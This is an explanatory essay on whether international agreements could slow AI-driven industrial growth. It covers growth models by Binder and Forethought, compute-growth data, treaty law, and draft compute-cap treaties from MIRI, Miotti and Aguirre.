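# Whether international regulation could slow AI-driven industrial expansion, and why it might not be adopted

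## What would be slowed, and what a binding agreement is

An industrial explosion is economic growth that speeds up because automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. It has not happened and may never happen. People who expect one mostly argue that if artificial intelligence (AI) systems can direct or do most of the work people do now, the supply of workers will no longer limit how fast industry grows. Some of them propose a treaty binding states to slow this growth enough for governments to keep up. Would such a treaty slow growth by much, and would states, above all the United States and China, sign it and keep to it? The answers could easily differ, because no state may be willing to sign a treaty strict enough to work.

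### How the loop would work

Factories have been replacing workers with machines for two centuries without causing explosive industrial growth. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very fast AI progress, this is because the machines still needed people to work alongside them. A firm that buys a hundred more lathes but hires no one to run them gets little extra output.

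AI would remove that bottleneck by taking over first cognitive labour (design, planning, management and research) and then, through robots it controls, manual labour. After that, machines could extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips that run the AI. The more of this output goes back into making machines, the faster the stock of machines grows. This physical growth would also supply the chips and electricity to run more AI.

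Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, splits AI-driven industrial expansion into stages. In the first, people still do the manual work and AI directs them, for instance by watching through a worker's phone camera and giving advice. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers who move into manual jobs. This gain comes only once, because people can only work so efficiently and directing them better does not produce more of them. Growth starts to compound in the second stage, when robots do the manual work and so can make more robots. A large set of factories would do this collectively, each making parts for the others' machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The last stage, in which microscopic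 machines build almost anything, is far more speculative, and the case for or against a treaty depends little on it.

Forethought expects the physical loop to start later than the cognitive one and to run more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied, and data on how people do them is expensive to collect. There is also a plain difference in copying. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that has perfected a humanoid robot still needs years to build millions of them. (Forethought's tentative guess for the first doublings of the robot stock is a year to a few years each.)

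Physical limits would eventually stop the growth, but not soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that people now produce energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Only cost, engineering problems or politics could slow the growth early on.

### How fast computing capacity is growing now

Compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI, is one part of the loop that is already growing very fast. It is mostly in AI chips and data centres. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, reported in *Data Insights* in October 2026 that new global capacity doubles about every nine months. They measured the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown,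 but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

The figure describes additions, not the total. The two now grow at similar rates. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. Under a limit, their growth rates would diverge. Suppose yearly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, so that the latest year's chips make up 60% of all those ever sold. If governments then froze chip production, holding yearly sales at that level rather than ending them, the stock would still grow by 60% in the first year, about 38% in the second and 27% in the third.

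The choice of unit also matters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures sales in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number sold. The speeds are specifications rather than measured performance, and for most of the estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. The data cover the largest chip designers, include chips not yet installed, and do not subtract retired chips.

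The measure combines growth in the number of chips with improvements in the chips themselves, and a regulator would have to separate the two. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs, the AI chips Broadcom supplies for Google, that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. A quota on the number of chips would have missed a good part of that increase in computing power. Computing power can also understate the change. Jason Li estimated in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

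None of this is an industrial explosion yet. People still design the chips and construct the buildings, and investors pay for them. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest buyers would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of that year. The buildout could therefore slow without a treaty, and any estimate of a treaty's effect has to account for that possibility rather than assume that current growth would otherwise continue.

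### What makes an agreement binding

A country can slow its own chip plants or data centres by ordinary law, but slowing them worldwide takes an agreement among several countries. Such agreements vary widely in what they commit countries to. A binding agreement is one that states must follow under international law. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* covers any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* adds the most important test, that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties.

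A declaration usually fails that test, often because governments choose the word to show that they are only stating aspirations. The 1992 Rio Declaration is the guide's example. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, so one has to read the text to know whether a declaration is binding.

A dialogue commits states to even less, since they agree only to talk. The United States and China have one on AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) counted this among useful steps from a meeting without major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the first session was due by November. Such a channel might prevent a misunderstanding from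 turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit chips.

Parallel national laws are a closer substitute. If the United States and China each banned AI training runs above the same size, the effect on industry could equal that of a treaty while both laws stood. But neither country would have any obligation to the other, so either could repeal its law at any time, and neither would gain the right to inspect the other's data centres.

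A treaty takes effect in steps, and a reluctant government can stop at any of them. The first step is signature, which normally commits a state to little. Signing shows willingness to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying the treaty, a state consents to the obligations themselves, usually after its parliament has approved them and passed any laws they require. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* points out that there is generally no deadline for ratification.

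A treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force, and the negotiators choose the condition for that. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed ratification by any sixty states. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by every state on a list in its annex, so any one of them can prevent it from entering into force. The choice would be awkward for an AI agreement, because a limit without the United States or China would leave out much of what it is meant to limit, while a clause requiring both to ratify would give each a veto. Some treaties let states apply the terms provisionally before entry into force, but a state can generally end provisional application whenever it likes.

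A state can withdraw from a treaty under the treaty's withdrawal clause, if there is one. Otherwise, it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Quarterly additions in this industry grow 2.5-fold in a year, so the length of the notice period deserves more debate than it gets in most treaty negotiations.

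No world police force enforces treaties. Treaties provide for negotiation, arbitration or a court case, and many disarmament treaties add monitoring and reporting duties. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances adopted a detailed procedure for dealing with members that do not comply. Beyond such measures, it is mostly the other parties who must impose consequences for violations, which they can do only if they detect them.

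### Where a limit could attach

An agreement has to restrict something in particular. The loop has six points at which it could do so.

- Chip production. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs: advanced logic wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the packaging that joins the pieces of a chip, and high-bandwidth memory. A cap on any of them would slow everything downstream, eventually including robots, but it would leave alone the chips that companies already own.
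- Data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI calculated, so a regulator would have few owners to deal with. It would have to be quick, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.
- Training runs. A training threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement forbids or supervises the training of a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, added up over the whole run.
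- Research. In early 2025 the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If that rate holds, a fixed threshold permits, after two years, models that would have needed nine times the threshold at the start. Hence the idea of restricting research into better methods as well, which means restricting what people and AI systems may work on and not only what they may build.
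- Energy. AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A limit could apply to the power supply of data centres alone or to new power plants in general. The second would also slow robot factories, along with hospitals and steelworks.
- Robots and factories. This is the only point that touches the physical loop directly. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever left a factory when Forethought wrote in May 2025, so a limit could come before most of the industry exists. The trouble is definition. Forethought expects humanoids to give way to all sorts of specialised machines, and an agreement that counts only robots with two legs would soon count the wrong thing.

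### Three things that "slowing" can mean

A limit can delay the start of growth, lower its rate, or cap its total. People tend to use "slow" for all three, but their effects differ greatly. The table shows this for a stock of robots that starts at 1 in year 0 and would double every year without a limit. It gives the size of the stock if growth starts three years later, if doubling takes two years, and if the stock is capped at 100.

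| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 32 | 1,024 | about 1,000,000 |
| Later start | 4 | 128 | about 131,000 |
| Lower growth rate | about 6 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Ceiling | 32 | 100 | 100 |

Each of the three limits gives the smallest stock at one of the three dates. The ceiling has had no effect by year 5, but by year 20 it is by far the tightest limit. A claim that one agreement would slow the explosion more than another is therefore incomplete without a date.

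The three can also interact. A pause in training means a later start, but if chip plants keep running during the pause, developers will have more compute when they resume and will make up some of the lost time. Steady doubling is also a simplification. Forethought expects cheaper robots to raise the growth rate, and holds that if robot technology were fixed and resources weren't scarce, growth would continue at a constant rate. Freezing the technology would therefore prevent acceleration but not stop growth.

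The limit people propose most readily is a limit on training. Training produces a model, but a robot's daily work depends on inference, which is the running of a trained model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the two as separate uses of compute, and an agreement can stop one without stopping the other. If a model can already control a robot well enough to do factory work when a training ban begins, its owner can copy it into every new robot. The number of robots then depends on factories, materials, power and chips for inference, none of which the ban restricts. Robots could even keep getting cheaper, because manufacturing costs tend to fall with experience. The price of solar panels per watt, for example, fell more than 200-fold after 1976, while installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold.

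The same ban would cause a much longer delay if no existing model can control robots well enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names control and cost as the main barriers to capable robots, and treats control as a problem of better algorithms and larger AI systems. In 2025 it compared the general dexterity of robots to that of an extremely drunk person. A ban adopted at that stage could delay the start of the physical loop for as long as it held, provided it also covered the smaller training runs that companies use to teach robots to move. If the ban came a few years later, the necessary model might already exist and be ready to copy.

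## Growth models: how fast automated industry could expand and what a limit would change

If a training ban comes too late to keep capable models out of robots, growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. The most detailed estimate of that speed comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder finds that if AI and robots did all the work people do now, and production methods otherwise stayed the same, output could double in about a year, compared with a few decades at present.

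That figure is the maximum for today's methods, and the economy would reach it only by reinvesting everything it produces. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, seems right to object that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The calculation is still useful for thinking about a treaty, because a treaty could change several of the inputs.

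### From purchase records to a growth rate

Binder starts from an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product. Car makers buy steel, for example, and steel makers buy coal and electricity. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Binder uses the 398 that the tables also list as products, because the calculation needs a square table. He adds data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out, along with data on the public roads, water systems and power plants that private firms rely on.

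In an economy without foreign trade, output has four uses. Firms use up some of it in making other things, some replaces worn-out capital, some becomes new capital, and households consume the rest. Set consumption to zero, let every industry grow at the same rate g, and the accounts balance when:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

For example, suppose an economy makes only one product, and each dollar of yearly output requires 80 cents' worth of machines and buildings, uses up 50 cents of inputs, and wears out 10 cents of capital. That leaves 40 cents a year to spend on new capital, which is half the value of the existing capital, so the yearly growth rate g is 0.5.

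With 398 products, each of these amounts becomes a large table, and the industries have to grow at the same rate because they supply one another. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, and reaching it requires a particular mix of industries. (In linear algebra, the rate is an eigenvalue and the mix is its eigenvector.) Growth compounds continuously, so a rate of 0.59 a year multiplies output by e^0.59, or about 1.8, every year.

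The rate depends heavily on how many hours the machines run. If labour cost nothing, it would be 0.61 at American plants' current operating hours. It would be 0.85 at "emergency" utilisation, where plants run day and night as in wartime but still stop for maintenance, and 1.38 if no machine ever stopped. Binder expects utilisation in a robot economy to fall between the emergency and non-stop levels.

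Replacing workers costs money, so Binder adds two industries to the 398. One makes robot bodies for $30,000 each, and a robot working almost around the clock replaces about four full-time employees. The other runs data centres and sells computing to everyone else, including the computing that controls the robots. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to replace a worker, so Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much would match the human brain. The plausible range of that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand. At the central value, one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. Paying for the robots and computing lowers growth only from 0.85 to 0.79 at emergency utilisation.

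Construction time matters more. Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy is growing, the more output is lost by not putting that steel into machines that are already making other machines. If capital sits idle for L years before it starts work, the economy needs e^(gL) times as much of it, where g is the annual growth rate. The growth rate now appears on both sides of the equation, so Binder solves for it iteratively. In the one-product economy, a lag of one year would cut growth from 0.5 to about 0.35 per year. Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The six-month lag corresponds to about a year of building, because materials arrive gradually during construction.

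The table gives the growth rate per year as he adds each of these costs, and finally consumption.

| | Current hours | Emergency | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With lags but no consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in about nine months if machines never stop. Adding consumption lengthens these doubling times to about 2.2 years and 1.2 years.

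The last row uses a standard formula for dividing output between the present and the future, g = (r − ρ)/η. Here r is the growth rate with full reinvestment, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The published rates fit η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.10. Growth is then (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.327 for emergency utilisation and (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.567 for non-stop use. The table gives 0.32 and 0.57, and the differences are due to rounding. With these values, the economy reinvests roughly 55 to 60% of its net output. A discount rate of 10% a year is steep, though it might be reasonable for people who think a catastrophe is likely. With no discounting, growth at emergency utilisation would be 0.39.

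The results don't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable for this purpose. The 18 countries do not include China, which is important to any agreement. Binder's use of only two lags for the whole economy also makes little difference. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, giving each sector its own lag produces a rate of 0.68, compared with 0.63 from the simpler method.

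### Why the first decade would probably be slower

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with 5%. The United States could not grow that fast immediately, because it has too few of the machines that make machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then grew at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, it would reach about 42 times today's level ten years after full automation, compared with 365 times if it grew at that rate from the start.

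Oil would also run short. According to Binder, building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves, and at 0.59 a year the economy would reach that size in less than two and a half years. He allows for this, and for poorer ores, by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction require, which lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70. But his separate calculations for a fully electric economy give only 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear plants, before accounting for construction lags. A rate of 0.59 therefore looks too high for a ten-year boom using today's methods.

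Methods would improve. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) mentions another of Binder's calculations, for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks. The basic model has errors in both directions, and it isn't obvious which are larger.

### Rougher estimates, and a count of actual robots

Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note on the industrial explosion also arrives at a doubling time of about a year. One of its methods compares American manufacturing's annual value added with the capital it uses. The value added is about half the value of the factories and machines, so if all of it were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Night shifts and better management by AI could bring that down to a year or less.

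Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price covers only the use of an existing factory. Building new factories costs more, especially in a hurry, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management shortens it to about a year. Binder's cheaper robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy in his model still takes about a year to double because it also has to reproduce buildings, machine tools and power plants.

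The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of output with capital, and all of these calculations assume today's prices and production methods.

Forethought and Binder differ on acceleration. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and each takes a year at first. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Binder's rates don't include this acceleration. They roughly describe a world that banned further research just after it had automated everything, which makes them relevant to a treaty.

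Current robot production suggests slower growth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that production doubles about every three years on average across five types of robot. Output of industrial arms takes about eight years to double, while output of humanoids doubles every six months. However, only about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, mostly for research or marketing.

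If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work, their production might surge as production of other goods has in the past, mostly in wartime. In comparable surges, the yearly growth multiple (one year's output divided by the previous year's) rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for instance, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. At similar rates, output of the established types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months.

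Building new factories would delay growth in humanoid robot production. A robot plant takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Parts could also run out, especially reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world's current supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if it all went to them. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030.

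Reducers would be harder to ration than chips because they are much easier to make. Manufacturers don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding supply. In a surge, output could rise 10- to 30-fold, so a quota would have to cover many new producers.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout and mostly leave out robots that help to build robots, so their study covers the years before that feedback loop becomes significant. It is compatible with Binder, who expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation, but it suggests that the first wave would be slow enough for governments to see it coming.

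### The case against double-digit growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Ben Moll and Alex Imas argued in September 2026 that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a brief summary of their argument, lists the kinds of forecasts they dispute, from the 10 to 15% a year suggested by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to talk of yearly doublings in the 2030s.

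Much of this scepticism rests on the idea of weak links. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* explains that economists such as Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti regard production bottlenecks as a serious constraint on growth. If AI did an architect's work for nothing, a house would still need bricks and bricklayers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%, a gain that would still take decades to arrive.

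How much free cognitive labour raises output depends on how easily abundant inputs can replace scarce ones, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Under the standard formula, when σ is below 1, making half of all inputs unlimited multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). An elasticity of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.19, the same 19% gain. At 0.5 output doubles, and at 0.6 it nearly triples.

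Epoch AI's growth model uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth passes 30% a year once AI has automated roughly 50 to 70% of tasks, and much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. Epoch AI considers growth that fast implausible. Still, a modest change in one poorly known number changes the result from a mild boom to explosive growth.

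Binder replies that the economists have changed the premise. Jones assumes that cognitive labour is free but the other half of inputs remains scarce. Binder assumes that robots do the manual work too, and that the economy can produce more of these machines. A forecast of slow growth then amounts to a technological forecast that full automation won't happen.

The disagreement is then about whether AI that can do every office job can also run a factory. Binder thinks it can, since remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have also done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, which suggests that control has held robots back more than hardware has. This is a decent argument, but his examples of what AI-controlled robots do today, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, are much simpler than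 maintaining a steel mill.

Both sides could be right. Binder gives no date for full automation and mentions both 2030 and 2050 as possibilities, so growth could stay below 10% for 15 years and take off afterwards. The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, because prices would change too much for GDP to mean much. Epoch AI notes that real GDP growth could even fall during full automation.

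Binder argues that if a few tasks prove hard to automate, workers displaced from all the others could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

### Where a rule would enter the calculation

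Binder's equations contain no term for regulation. According to a summary of Forethought's interview with him, yearly doubling would occur even under heavy regulation. That may be true under the regulation American industry already has, since the tables cover firms that were complying with building codes and environmental law in 2017. But it can't be true under every rule that governments might write to slow growth.

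A rule could lengthen construction. With an equipment lag of about five weeks, and before the extra cost of mining and energy, Binder's emergency growth rate is 0.66 per year when structures take an average of six months to become useful. It falls to 0.59 with a one-year lag and 0.48 with a two-year lag. Going from six months to two years would reduce ten-year growth from about 735-fold to about 120-fold, though the economy would still double every 17 months.

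A delay has to tie up capital to keep slowing growth. If a firm must wait two years for a permit but spends nothing until it arrives, it can apply early for the factories it expects to need later. The first factories come two years late, but after that the wait need not slow growth. Inspections that hold up finished plants slow growth more, as does a fixed number of permits.

Governments could instead reduce reinvestment, for example by taxing new factories or requiring firms to supply more to consumers. Halving the share of net output that goes into growth halves the growth rate. Restricting investment from the ordinary economy in the automated one would do much less. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder treats automated industry as a separate sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives outside investment. Outside investment affects how soon the sector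 becomes large, but not its eventual growth rate. With 13% of GDP flowing in each year, total output doubles in about five years. With 0.1% it takes about twelve, so cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years.

A cap on a single industry could slow growth far more. The model's industries use one another's output in fixed proportions, so if electricity supply could grow by only 5% a year, every other industry would eventually slow to 5% as well. The slowdown would take time because factories could first take over power that homes and offices use now.

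If AI algorithms keep improving at their current pace, freezing the stock of chips would not slow industry without a limit on research as well. Chips look like an even better target in the model because data centres account for only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy and every robot depends on them, but the model assumes fixed technology. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. If that continued, AI could do twice as much work each year on the same chips. This is a growth rate of 0.69, which is higher than the 0.59 that industry could manage anyway.

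Regulation could also make robots and compute more expensive. Binder wrote in August 2026 that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect growth significantly, but his earlier figures suggest it would. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 if robots cost ten times as much and need ten times the compute. Over ten years, before lags, that reduces growth from about 2,700-fold to about 100-fold.

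A ban on fossil fuels would have about the same effect, judging by the rates of 0.45 and 0.50 for a fully electric economy. Governments could impose one for reasons unrelated to AI.

An international agreement could also deliberately create a weak link by reserving some tasks for people. If it reserved one task in twenty, then by Binder's reasoning about unautomated tasks, output could not exceed roughly 20 times its present level, however many robots there were. The limit would last only as long as the rule. Firms would have a strong incentive to redesign production to eliminate the reserved tasks, and inspectors would have to decide what counts as a task.

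The table uses simple arithmetic with Binder's rates to compare a later start with slower growth. It gives output as a multiple of the starting level for unrestricted growth at 0.59 a year, slower growth at 0.32, and no growth for five years followed by growth at 0.59. The calculation ignores the slow transition from today's economy.

| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 throughout | 365 | about 133,000 |
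| 0.32 throughout | 25 | about 600 |
| Five-year delay, then 0.59 | 19 | about 7,000 |

The 20-year figure for unrestricted growth is impossible on Earth if energy use rises in step with output, because the economy would need more energy than the planet receives from the Sun. Of the other two rows, the delay holds output slightly lower at ten years. The slower rate becomes the tighter limit just before year eleven, and by year 20 it allows less than a tenth as much output as the delay. A pause therefore helps most if governments use it to prepare a limit that will last.

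### Binder's argument that restraint would not last

Binder compares two hypothetical countries with equal output, each able to grow at 0.80 a year if it reinvests everything. One does so and the other reinvests half. After two years the first has slightly more than twice the output of the second, and if the pattern continued, it would have over seven times as much after five. Firms and individuals face similar pressure on a smaller scale, so Binder suspects that actual reinvestment might be higher than the savings formula implies.

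The gap would matter for security as well as wealth. Binder argues that an automated economy could produce more of every kind of weapon than any rival, without needing workers. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems, and the temptation to allow them would remain.

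This argument is about stopping an industrial explosion altogether. Binder accepts that regulation would slow one but doesn't estimate by how much. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* goes a little further, suggesting that intense regulation might be enough to prevent a massive acceleration. But it too doubts that such regulation would be adopted, given the strong incentives to develop AI and the falling cost of doing so.

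The two-country example is a better argument against acting alone than against a treaty, because if both countries reinvest half, neither gains on the other. A treaty would add an incentive to cheat, and the danger depends on how soon the other side finds out. A country that secretly returned to full reinvestment would be 22% ahead after six months and 49% ahead after a year.

How long a country outside the agreement would need to catch up with its members depends on its size. A country with 2% of the members' combined industrial output would need between six and seven years if it automated fully and grew at 0.59 a year while the members' output stayed constant. One with a third of their output would need less than two years. Both estimates assume the country could get the initial robots and chips, quite possibly from the members.

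## Draft agreements: what they would restrict and what they would leave free

A treaty that held two countries to the same rate of reinvestment would answer Binder's objection to acting alone, but none of the best-known drafts would do this. Researchers and campaigners wrote them to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The drafts therefore restrict the training of models and the use of chips, and would slow industry only as a side effect. They show what a treaty could say and where its gaps would be, but they are not evidence that any state would sign or obey it.

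### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Under the council, a technical body would supervise training, chips and research. Other states would join later, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to those that stayed out.

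*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same training limits but a council of fifteen states that decides mostly by majority. The United States or China could therefore lose a vote about its own data centres, and neither seems likely to accept that.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Companies could keep using those older models. They could also train them further (post-training), using at most 10^23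 FLOP per run.

The rules on chips follow from these thresholds. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site declared to the technical body and open to inspectors. States would have 120 days to find and register all such groups. Someone using 16 unregistered H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed could reach 10^22 FLOP and break the reporting rule in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24 and break the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours.

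Chip plants could keep working as long as inspectors could track every AI chip from the factory to a declared site. The council could also cap yearly production at a level that allows for replacing ageing chips and modest growth in approved uses. This clause comes closest to limiting industrial growth directly, but the cap is optional and the agreement gives no figure for it. The cap is meant to prevent breakout, in which a party secretly or openly resumes the banned activity to gain a lead. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and chip plants, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to make a superintelligence. They decided against it, mainly to preserve the benefits of existing models.

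That choice depends on how much models can advance superintelligence through inference, that is, just by running. In August 2025, it was not obvious to Scher and colleagues that existing models could do much. They warn that once a model can automate a large part of AI research, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which would be far more invasive. Models have improved a great deal since then, so negotiators would have to make this judgement again before adopting the text.

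The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would undermine a fixed threshold. The restrictions would cover more effective or cheaper ways to train general-purpose models, methods of training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. The limits on chip research would also affect industry, because a freeze on chip design would gradually end the growth in computing power that comes from better chips.

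A state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage or seize the chips and, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

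The council needs consensus to find a violation or approve a surprise inspection, so either the United States or China could block action against itself. In practice, each would have to rely on its own intelligence service and on the threat of acting alone.

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all of this at once. In its *Summary* of the agreement, the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They then warn each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits.

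### An older cap and a higher one

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had proposed the same ceiling two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The text is now mainly of historical interest because it left most of the inspection rules, and the agency to enforce them, to later negotiations. But it is much stricter than the MIRI draft in that it would ban possessing or using models above 10^24 FLOP, as well as training them. In mid-2025, this would have meant switching off the 50 to 100 models that the MIRI draft would let companies keep. Miotti would also ban human-level AI outright, however little compute it took to train, but gives no test for recognising it.

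*Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, would set the training cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. It would also limit any one AI system to 10^20 operations per second. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP would be enough in a little over six years to train a model that takes 10^27 today. Aguirre does not propose a general ban on algorithm research, and would instead have an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve.

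Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than developers usually do. Companies often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* include the compute that went into the large model in the small model's total. Without such a rule, a developer could pass the abilities of a forbidden model to one that appeared well under the cap.

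Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Those in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. They could report their location, block connections to unapproved chips and stop after an agreed amount of computing. The United States would start on its own by asking companies to pause training above the cap, and might lift the pause if other countries did not follow. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and any other country that makes advanced chips. Aguirre concedes that the scheme would weaken over time, because faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips, under its controls.

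The table compares the three drafts.

| | Miotti | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^27 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP |
| Running models | Ban above the same cap | Ban above the same cap, plus a speed limit | Free for existing models on monitored chips |
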